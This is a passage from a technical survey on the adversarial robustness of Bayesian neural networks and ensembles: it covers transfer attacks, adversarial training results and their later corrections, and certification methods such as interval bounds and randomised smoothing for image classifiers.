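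An approximate posterior can help an attacker even if it is too crude to protect a classifier. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) built surrogate networks by sampling approximately from the posterior. This raised the success rates of four standard attacks by up to 83 percentage points, including attacks on targets with a different architecture. On ImageNet, the method reached a 94% success rate and took 2.4 exaflops (billions of billions of operations) to train, compared with 11.6 for an ensemble of separately trained networks.

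*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) cites evidence that attacks consistently transfer better to an unknown network when the attacker averages the surrogate networks' raw scores rather than their probabilities or losses. Attacks can also transfer to networks trained on adversarial inputs. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averaged the scores of two ordinary networks to create adversarial images, then used them against three adversarially trained networks with markedly more success than earlier attacks.

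### Ensemble defences of 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report large gains from ensemble defences without testing them against an adaptive attack. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) protects a simulated driving agent by passing its observations through three filters and averaging the results. One filter adds random noise, and the other two reconstruct the observation from a compressed version. On a motorway, the average collision rate under attack fell from 0.50 to 0.09 with all three filters, but only to about 0.25 with any one alone. However, the attack was FGSM computed on the unprotected agent, so it took no account of the filters. An attacker could include the two reconstruction filters in the gradient directly and use EOT for the random noise.

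Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, use one network and several blurred or otherwise altered views of each picture. Their method, SAFER, drops the view that agrees least with the rest and gives more weight to those that agree most. It assumes that blurring weakens the attacker's change, so the original picture will agree least with the other views. Koziak and Guo tested it with PGD inputs built in advance on a surrogate network. The attack by He and colleagues on median filters gives reason to doubt the assumption, because it produced changes that survived smoothing without being any larger.

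Outside image classification, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combined adversarial training with ensembles of boosted trees to detect intrusions in computer networks. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained ones and 3% against the ensemble. All of these attacks were transferred from other models, and differences among an ensemble's members help most against attacks of this kind. The result doesn't show how the ensemble would fare against a direct attack.

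*AdROD* (2026) comes closest to averaging over parameter settings. It protects the object detectors of self-driving cars from adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in view of the camera. A "hypernetwork", a network that outputs the weights of another network, generates many detectors, and a training penalty keeps their weights different. The developers found that this diversity was not enough by itself. Transforming the input as well reduced the attack's success rate by a further 26 percentage points on average, but lowered accuracy on ordinary scenes.

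Other designs begin with a network that already has some resistance. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, take one adversarially trained network and make several smaller copies by removing different parameters from each. They choose copies that rarely fail together, using the score

$$RD = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}$$

where $p_{\text{one}}$ is the chance that an attack fools one randomly chosen copy, and $p_{\text{two}}$ is the chance that it fools two. If an attack fools each copy 40% of the time, the score is 0.6 when failures are independent and 0 when the copies always fail together. On CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the ensemble was more robust than earlier ways of shrinking adversarially trained networks. To save time it consults its copies one by one and stops when it judges the answer safe, so a suitable adaptive attack would concentrate on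 the copies that it consults first. The diversity score has the same limitation as tests of transfer, because it counts joint failures only under the attacks used to compute it.

Among these recent proposals, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) did test its defense against an attack designed for BNNs. It trains a variational BNN on anticipated attacks and evaluates it with a version of PGD+, Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack.

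## What does Bayesian averaging add to training on attacks?

Averaging combines networks that have already learned which patterns to rely on. Adversarial training changes what they learn by training them on altered pictures with the correct labels. Several groups have combined the two methods and reported more robustness than adversarial training gives alone. Judging those reports requires separating the effect of averaging from that of adversarial training.

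### Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst altered version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i', y_i)$$

The maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

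1. Take a minibatch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD against the current network to alter each picture within the budget.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next minibatch, attacking the updated network.

With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Training on attacks can teach a network to ignore weak inputs that an attacker can reverse, which averaging can't do. Suppose that changing the class shifts one input by 1 and each of 100 other inputs by 0.05, and that all the inputs are noisy. A network that adds them all up has $1 + 100 \times 0.05 = 6$ units of evidence for the right class. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can remove $101 \times 0.1 = 10.1$ units, which reverses the answer. A network that uses only the strong input has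 1 unit of evidence, and the attacker can remove only 0.1.

Ordinary training uses the weak inputs because together they help overcome the noise. With enough data, every sampled network in a BNN learns to use them in the same direction, so the weights on these inputs don't cancel in the average. Adversarial training drops the weak inputs because under attack each does more harm than good. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

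According to Feng and colleagues, after nearly a decade of proposed defences, only results from adversarial training had held up at the usual budgets. The common benchmark, RobustBench, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 using synthetic training images, and predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling.

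These rankings depend on the budget. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues varied it in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places under straight-line distance. A lead of a few points at one budget is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, applied adversarial training to a variational BNN. Each parameter has its own bell curve, and training minimises

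$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[L(\theta, x_i', y_i)\right] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right)$$

The attacker now looks for one change that raises the average loss of the sampled networks. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the prior, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ of at most 1, where setting $\alpha$ below 1 is a form of cooling.

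Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), and a 143-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked with PGD, typically for 20 steps. They found that averaging 10 to 20 sampled networks was enough for prediction. The figures after the budget are percentage accuracies.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Budget | Adversarial training: no attack | PGD | Adv-BNN: no attack | PGD |
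|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.035 | 80.3 | 31.1 | 79.7 | 45.4 |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 0.035 | 63.2 | 27.4 | 59.9 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet-143 | 18,073 | 0.01 | 48.7 | 23.0 | 47.3 | 39.3 |

The adversarially trained BNN gained 10 to 16 points under attack and lost at most about 3 without one. A BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, so the researchers attributed the gain to the combination of Bayesian averaging and adversarial training.

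However, the CIFAR-10 baseline looks weak. Interpolating between the attack budgets Liu and colleagues tested puts its accuracy under attack at about 37% for a budget of 0.031. Dbouk and Shanbhag later got 45.7% at that budget from a single adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small network. The architectures differ, but better training of the baseline might have removed much of the gap.

### The correction

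The attack on Adv-BNN sampled one new network at each PGD step and followed that network's gradient. Liu and colleagues expected the sampling noise to cancel over many steps, and reported that even 1,000 steps hardly lowered accuracy further. But extra steps are a poor substitute for averaging the gradient over several networks at each step.

In the earlier example of a noisy gradient, a single draw gave the right sign for a pixel only 54% of the time. If each step moves the pixel by a tenth of the budget, it wanders back and forth within the allowed range. However long the attack runs, the pixel's average position is only about halfway from its original value to the limit that is best for the attack. Averaging 100 draws at each step gives the right sign 84% of the time and keeps the pixel within about 2% of that limit on average.

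Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10 with averaged gradients. He used the pretrained networks that Liu and colleagues had released, ran the attack for 150 steps, and averaged the predictions of 40 sampled networks. He also tuned ordinary adversarial training and trained a new Adv-BNN on the stronger attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent. An ordinary network makes no random draws, so one kind of PGD is enough to test it.

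| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, tuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At the smaller budget, Liu and colleagues had reported a lead of 10.2 points for the BNN. Tuning the baseline removed 3.2 points and the better attack another 7.3, leaving the BNN slightly behind. At the larger budget, it was 2.2 points behind.

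The retrained BNN led by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 at the larger. With 8,000 test images, chance could easily produce the smaller lead but not the larger. Zimmermann thought a difference in tuning might explain the advantage and did not consider it significant.

The original Adv-BNN may still have had one benefit, since at a budget of 0.035 it was as robust as the tuned network but six points more accurate on unaltered pictures. However, Zimmermann's attack averages the networks' separate gradients, and Feng and colleagues later found that this is usually weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. The BNN's true robust accuracy may therefore be lower than he reported, but this problem doesn't affect the ordinary network's figure. He did not test CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so the larger gains reported on those datasets remain uncorrected.

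### A distribution over attacks

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, put a probability distribution over the altered training data as well as over the parameters. They reasoned that a network trained on one worst-case attack could fail against a stronger or different one. Their method alternates between two random draws:

$$p(\tilde{D} \mid \theta, D) \propto \exp\left(L(\tilde{D}; \theta) - \alpha\, c(\tilde{D}, D)\right), \qquad p(\theta \mid \tilde{D}) \propto \exp\left(-L(\tilde{D}; \theta)\right) p(\theta)$$

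The attacker draws altered data $\tilde{D}$ that give the current network a high loss $L$, subject to a penalty $c$ for changing the original data. The defender then draws parameters with a low loss on the altered data.

This procedure is Gibbs sampling, which requires both formulas to come from one joint distribution over data and parameters. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that these two don't. The defender's formula requires the joint distribution to contain the factor $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, and the attacker's requires $e^{+L}$. The two could be reconciled only if the extra factor $e^{2L}$ did not depend on the parameters, but the loss does depend on them. The sampled networks therefore aren't draws from a posterior, though they may still be robust.

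The gains from *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) were small. Ye and Zhu used five posterior samples and tested on Fashion-MNIST and traffic-sign images. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer called the method slightly better than other kinds of adversarial training, and another noted that it was slightly worse at small budgets.

The unified framework, from 2025, builds a consistent version. It treats the attack as a random channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ that turns a picture $x$ into an altered one $x'$, and assumes during training that the label depends on $x'$. Each training example then contributes

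$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\left[p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\right]$$

to the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives a "robust posterior". If the channel always produces the worst-case picture, the prior is flat, and a single best setting replaces the posterior, the result is ordinary adversarial training.

Feng and colleagues argue that Adv-BNN and similar methods depart from standard Bayesian inference because these methods replace the training data with altered data during training. The resulting distribution therefore doesn't approximate the posterior for the original data. The unified framework resolves this by changing the model so that the likelihood includes the alterations. Its posterior is valid, but it applies to attacked data, so the channel that describes the alterations has to resemble the attacks the model will face.

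The framework's main experiment used a small convolutional BNN on MNIST. The attack budget was a straight-line distance of 2. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| Half unaltered, half one-step attacks | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| The same mixture, with random noise added to the attacks | 96 | 81 | 67 |
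| Random noise and three kinds of one-step attack | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Half unaltered, half from a second network that learns to attack | 96 | 81 | 60 |

The second row is the study's version of adversarial training. Adding noise to its attacks raised robust accuracy from 14% to 67%. But every model in the table is a BNN, so the experiment measures the benefit of varying the attack, not of averaging over parameters.

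The baseline also used one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method uses several steps. One-step training often produces a network that resists one-step attacks by masking its gradients. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) had already shown that a random starting point largely fixes this for ordinary networks and makes one-step training about as effective as training on PGD. The added noise may work for the same reason.

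The study's version of PGD+ is a weaker test than plain PGD. Its second stage raises entropy instead of lowering it, and the undefended network's accuracy was 53% under this attack and 6% under PGD.

The framework also offers a defence at prediction time. For each stored training picture, it estimates how likely an attack would be to turn that picture into the input. It then averages the network's predictions for the stored pictures, weighted by these likelihoods. The better version kept 81% accuracy under PGD, but had only 89% without an attack. With five posterior samples and 100 training pictures, it took 2.5 seconds per digit, about 1,500 times as long as the ordinary BNN.

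### Keeping the sampled networks different

Averaging can only help if the sampled networks differ, and adversarial training may make them more alike. *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* (Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2022) argues that the posterior of an adversarially trained BNN tends to collapse onto one mode, which is one of the separate regions of good parameter settings. Adv-BNN is especially prone to this because it models the parameters with independent bell curves, which can describe only one such region.

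Their method discourages the collapse and adds a second term to the training objective. The term is based on the idea that a robust network should learn the same information from a picture and its attacked copy, so it penalises any difference in what the network learns from them. Doan and colleagues prove that reducing this difference brings the loss on attacked pictures closer to the loss on ordinary ones.

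They reported up to 20% better robustness than adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD with a budget of 0.035, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Liu and colleagues claimed a smaller gain on the same datasets at the same budget. Feng and colleagues call the diagnosis of collapse interesting but did not re-test the method's robustness. Given the Adv-BNN correction, the result still needs to be tested with an attack on the averaged prediction and compared with a well-tuned ordinary baseline.

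### How much is left for averaging?

An adversarially trained BNN differs from an adversarially trained single network in three ways: it trains with random noise in its parameters, its objective has an additional penalty, and it averages at prediction time. To isolate the effect of averaging, a researcher could take one trained BNN and compare its averaged prediction with that of a single network that uses the mean of every parameter. Shen and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet without attacks and found that most of the accuracy gain came from training and only 0.2 points from averaging.

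None of the Adv-BNN results includes this comparison, so even the 2.6 points that remained after Zimmermann's correction can't be credited to averaging. Feng and colleagues also consider it unclear whether anything except adversarial training contributes to the remaining robustness. They cite Uchendu and colleagues (2021), who trained BNNs directly on adversarial inputs and found small improvements.

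Ensembles have somewhat better support, since the averaging method MRBoost does beat single networks, though with more computation.

### Why robust learning needs more data

Adversarial training needs more labels as well as more computation than standard training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a task learnable from one example can require many examples to learn robustly.

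In their main example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each of $d$ inputs is

$$x_j = y\,\theta_j + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the hidden values $\theta_j$ come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner has to estimate the hidden values. After $n$ training examples, the posterior mean of each one is

$$m_j = \frac{y_1 x_{1j} + \dots + y_n x_{nj}}{n + \sigma^2}$$

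which is the one-weight model again, with a different noise level.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and $\sigma = 5$. After one example, a typical posterior mean $m_j$ is only 0.2 in size, so each input is very weak evidence, but together the inputs classify new examples with 99.99% accuracy. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.5, they can shift any input whose $m_j$ is smaller than 0.5 by exactly $m_j$ against the true label. Judging from the training data, that input then looks the same for both classes. After one example, the attacker can do this to 99% of the inputs.

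More examples make the posterior means larger, because the learner becomes more certain of each hidden value. The table gives the highest robust accuracy, calculated from the posterior, that any method can guarantee on average against this attacker. For a million inputs the noise is $\sigma = 15.8$, so that one example still gives over 99.99% accuracy without an attack.

| Inputs | 1 example | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
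|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 77% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 71% | 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when the noise grows with the number of inputs in this way, robust learning needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d} / \log d$ examples. Their bound applies to every learning algorithm, including an exact Bayesian average with the correct prior. So in this example, averaging over the posterior can't remove the extra need for data, because a smaller training set doesn't contain enough information.

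The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs that can only be +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier can undo any small change to these inputs by first rounding them back to +1 or −1, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, are closer to this case than colour photographs are.

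A more informative prior could reduce the number of new examples needed. If a learner had already seen nine examples of the same task with 10,000 inputs, one more would take it to the table's ten-example column. But a single network can also use such knowledge, for example through pretraining, and both approaches still need a source for the additional information. The synthetic images in Bartoldson and colleagues' work are one non-Bayesian source.

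The experiments do not show that any adversarially trained BNN needs less data than a single network. Showing this would require training the BNN and a well-tuned single network on the same subsets of the training data, at several sizes, and comparing their robust accuracy. Neither Liu and colleagues' experiments nor those on the unified framework varied the number of training examples. The closest to a test of learning from limited data was STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, and there the BNN's large lead disappeared under the better attack.

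*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) studies linear regression, a simpler model than a neural network. It defines a robust posterior by putting an adversarial loss into a generalised form of Bayes' rule, then uses the training data to bound how well the resulting predictor will do on new data. A developer can use such a bound to check whether the existing examples are enough for a given guarantee, but it doesn't show that a non-Bayesian method would have needed more examples.

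## Can the robustness of a distribution over networks be proved?

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, whereas a certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The cancellation theorem doesn't provide a certificate because it describes the average gradient of infinitely wide networks, not the predictions of a particular trained model. A certificate for an ordinary network has to cover every input within the budget, and one for a BNN also has to cover a range of parameter settings.

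### Safe networks and safe decisions

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two guarantees. Let $T$ be the set of all inputs within the budget around a picture, and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs, such as those where the correct class scores highest. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe for every input in $T$:

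$$P_{\text{safe}} = P_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big(f_\theta(x') \in S \ \text{for all } x' \in T\big)$$

Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction picks the right class for every input in $T$.

$P_{\text{safe}}$ can be low when the averaged decision is safe, and high when it is not. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally probable networks. Each gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 throughout $T$, except in a small region where it gives 0, and no two of these regions overlap. Every network fails somewhere in $T$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. But at most one network fails at any given input, so the averaged probability of the correct class never falls below 0.81 and the decision is safe.

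Now suppose that six of the networks assign the correct class a probability of 0.55 throughout $T$, while the other four all assign it 0 at the same altered input. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 60%, but the averaged probability at that input is 0.33, so with two classes the decision is wrong. A defender who averages the networks therefore needs decision robustness, while probabilistic robustness suits a defender who draws a single network for each query.

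### Adding up boxes of parameters

Under a bell curve, any single parameter setting has zero probability, so checking networks one at a time would never prove anything about $P_{\text{safe}}$. Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of settings instead, where each parameter can take any value in an interval:

1. Draw a parameter setting from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each parameter vary by a fixed number of its standard deviations.
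3. Pass the input region and the box through the network together, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. This is called interval bound propagation.
4. Keep the box if every output within the final limits is acceptable. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept, allowing for overlaps.

The total is a lower limit on $P_{\text{safe}}$, because every network in the kept boxes is safe. Finding boxes in which every network fails gives an upper limit in the same way.

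For example, the calculation can be done for a network with two weights that computes $w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, where the attacker can move $x$ anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights have independent normal posteriors, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and an output above 0.3 is acceptable. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.

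| Box extends | Each weight | $w_1 x$ | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.54 to 1.54 | 0.32 to 2.16 | Keep |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.45 to 1.65 | 0.23 to 2.48 | Discard |

The smaller box contains 95.45% of each weight's distribution, and therefore 91.1% of the posterior. A neighbouring box, with $w_1$ between 1.4 and 2.0 and $w_2$ as before, also passes and raises the total to 93.3%. The true value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 99.8%, so the certificate is valid but loose.

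The same boxes can certify the decision. The averaged probability of the correct class is at least the sum, over the boxes, of each box's posterior probability times the lowest probability that any network in it gives that class. This bound assumes that every network outside the boxes gives the class a probability of 0. If the output is a score for one of two classes, the lowest score in the smaller box, 0.324, corresponds to a probability of 0.58. That box alone guarantees an average of at least $0.911 \times 0.58 = 0.53$, which is above 0.5, so the decision stays correct.

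In larger networks the intervals also become too wide, because they don't account for how the units depend on one another. Suppose a hidden unit lies between 1 and 2, and the scores of two classes are 1.5 times and 1 times its value. The first class always scores higher, but the intervals for the scores, 1.5 to 3 and 1 to 2, overlap. Linear bound propagation usually gives tighter limits by expressing them as linear functions of the inputs and parameters, but requires more computation.

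HMC gives a finite set of networks instead of a bell curve, so each box can shrink to a single point. With 100 draws, each network carries 1% of the probability. The certificate covers those 100 networks, not the exact posterior that HMC approximates. A deep ensemble is also a finite set of networks, so the same calculation would work for it.

### Reported certificates

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to variational BNNs on several tasks. The times in the table are for one bound or one picture.

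| Task | Network | Budget | Reported result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units | 0.016 to 0.05, depending on the input | 74% of 1.8 million regions safe | 0.5 |
| MNIST | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.075 | Correct class guaranteed over 0.5, on average | 25 |
| Traffic signs, two classes | Convolutional, 471,000 parameters | 2 brightness levels | 53.8% of 250 pictures certified | 34 |

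The collision networks advise a pilot whether and how sharply to turn. Their inputs are a few measurements of the two aircraft, so the researchers could divide the entire input space into regions and check every one, which took 61 hours. They called a region safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 98% and unsafe if it was below 5%. About 21% of regions were unsafe. The system was 92% accurate, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

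On traffic signs, ordinary training gave 98% accuracy, but the method couldn't certify any images. Special training made some certificates possible, but accuracy was then only 72% with two classes.

The method can also certify uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues report that no change of up to 0.06 to pictures of clothing could make the MNIST network more than 40% confident in any digit. Such a guarantee would rule out the attacks that made other BNNs confident about unfamiliar pictures.

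However, these figures don't fit the method as described. When the parameters follow independent bell curves, the probability of a box is a product of one factor per parameter. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that this product shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters grows. A box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of each curve, but only about 7% of the posterior for 1,000 parameters.

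For collision avoidance, Wicker and colleagues used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 parameters, five such boxes could contain at most 0.002% of the posterior, but a region was called safe only if the boxes contained at least 98%. The discrepancy is far greater for the MNIST network, which has about 100,000 parameters. Either the settings or the calculation must have differed from the description, and the certificates for variational networks need recomputing. Certificates for HMC samples avoid this problem because they don't use the product.

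Batten and colleagues found an error in the code for an earlier version of the method, from 2020. The code merged the boxes separately for each parameter before multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one box covers the lower half of the curve for both of two weights, and another covers the upper half for both. Each contains a quarter of the posterior, so together they contain half. But the code would report 100%, because the merged boxes cover each weight's whole curve. They do not say whether the 2023 results have the same error.

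### Boxes that grow

Batten and colleagues also improved the method by starting with a small box, enlarging it until the safety check fails, and extending it further in the directions that seem safe based on the gradient. The table compares their approach with fixed-size boxes, using the corrected code and the same number of checks. The last two columns give the average certified value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ in per cent.

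| Network | Budget | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 35.6 |

A box has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to contain half the posterior of the 128-unit network. Boxes that wide could pass verification because the standard deviations were only about 0.00001, so the networks in the posterior were nearly identical. The certificate is valid, but it covers something close to a single network. The network with two layers of 50 units had a posterior about a hundred times wider.

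The CIFAR-10 result uses a perturbation budget of zero, so it shows only that at least 35.6% of the posterior, on average, classifies the unaltered picture correctly. It doesn't measure robustness to attacks. Even this result was for a network in which only the last three layers were Bayesian.

### Certifying a sample of networks

An older approach avoids boxes by accepting a small chance of error. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw networks from the posterior, check each one with a method for ordinary networks, and count how many are safe. To estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within a margin $a$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of missing by more, they need

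$$n > \frac{1}{2a^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

networks. With both values at 0.075, that is 292, and fewer than 200 are enough if the answer is close to 0 or 1. The formula contains no number of parameters, so this method doesn't suffer from vanishing boxes. It does require a separate proof for every sampled network.

Cardelli and colleagues had such proofs only for a small task, in which a network with 512 hidden units told ones from sevens and the attacker could change only one small part of the picture. For all ten digits, and for a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million parameters, they used the FGSM and PGD attacks instead of proofs. Those results therefore estimate an upper limit on $P_{\text{safe}}$ and are not certificates. The digit tests took about two minutes per picture.

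The posteriors also differed on the small task. As the budget grew, the share of safe networks fell gradually with HMC but dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 with Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout networks apparently all failed at about the same point, which supports the suspicion that dropout understates uncertainty.

### Training for a certificate

The traffic-sign result suggests that a certificate is easier to obtain if the network is trained with one in mind. *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) changes the likelihood to account for both the original image and the worst input within the budget. Adversarial training estimates that worst case with PGD, whereas interval propagation gives a lower bound on the probability of the correct label that holds for every attack within the budget.

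With this training, Wicker certified up to 75% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.1, and up to 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 1 brightness level, an eighth of the usual budget. The largest change he could certify was roughly twice that after ordinary or PGD training. PGD training can stop attacks without narrowing the intervals, which would explain why it improved the certificates so little.

Wicker also reports that a variational BNN had a larger certified budget than the same architecture after ordinary training. This is one of the few certified comparisons between the two kinds of network, but it doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the other effects of variational training.

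### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing certifies much larger networks by averaging over inputs and leaving the parameters fixed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. The defender adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no change with a straight-line length below

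$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. If only two classes ever win, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 0.13 if the top class wins 60% of the copies, 0.64 if it wins 90%, and 1.16 if it wins 99%.

This is because moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two classes and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If the cloud's centre starts $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the boundary, the top class keeps its majority until the centre has moved that far.

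This argument applies to any classifier, whatever its size or internal structure. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. The defender can only estimate the shares from a sample, typically 100,000 copies, so the certificate has a chance of being wrong, usually 0.1%. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which is only about $3.8\sigma$ even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label.

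Ordinary smoothing certifies robustness only within a straight-line distance of the input, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes. This guarantee converts poorly into a limit on the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by $\varepsilon$ moves it a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\varepsilon$, so the usual limit of 8 brightness levels requires a radius of 1.74. An ImageNet picture usually has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against changes of about a third of a level per value.

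### Why ensembles enlarge the radius

Smoothing can use an ensemble as its classifier, which combines averaging over inputs with averaging over parameters. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains why this helps. The top class's lead over the runner-up varies across noisy copies of the input, and the classifier picks another class whenever that lead falls below zero. Averaging the scores of several networks reduces the variance of the lead without changing its average. The reduction is larger when the networks respond less alike to the noise, as with the correlated weights in the earlier linear example.

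Suppose the lead follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and there are only two classes. A single network is right on 84% of the copies, and the radius is $\sigma$. Averaging ten networks whose leads have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.55, which raises the share to 91% and the radius to $1.35\sigma$. Classifying more copies with a single network measures the 84% more precisely but doesn't raise it. For one picture that Horváth and colleagues modelled, using 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies raised it by 28%.

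The experiments used an ensemble of ten 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and an ensemble of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with $\sigma = 1$. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero in the average radius.

| Dataset and training | Average radius: one network | Ensemble | Certified at radius 1 (%): one network | Ensemble |
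|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy pictures | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy pictures with a consistency penalty | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with noise | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet, noisy pictures | 0.875 | 0.968 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet, noisy pictures with a consistency penalty | 1.022 | 1.108 | 35.0 | 37.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble helped most after the simplest training. The other two methods already train each network to respond consistently to noise, so averaging has less variance to remove. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the usual per-pixel budget, the best ensemble certified 25.0% of pictures and the best single network 23.4%, a difference of only eight pictures out of the 500 tested. Both figures are far below the 74% that the best adversarially trained network reached under AutoAttack, though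 part of that gap arises because a certificate based on straight-line distance must also cover changes outside the per-pixel budget.

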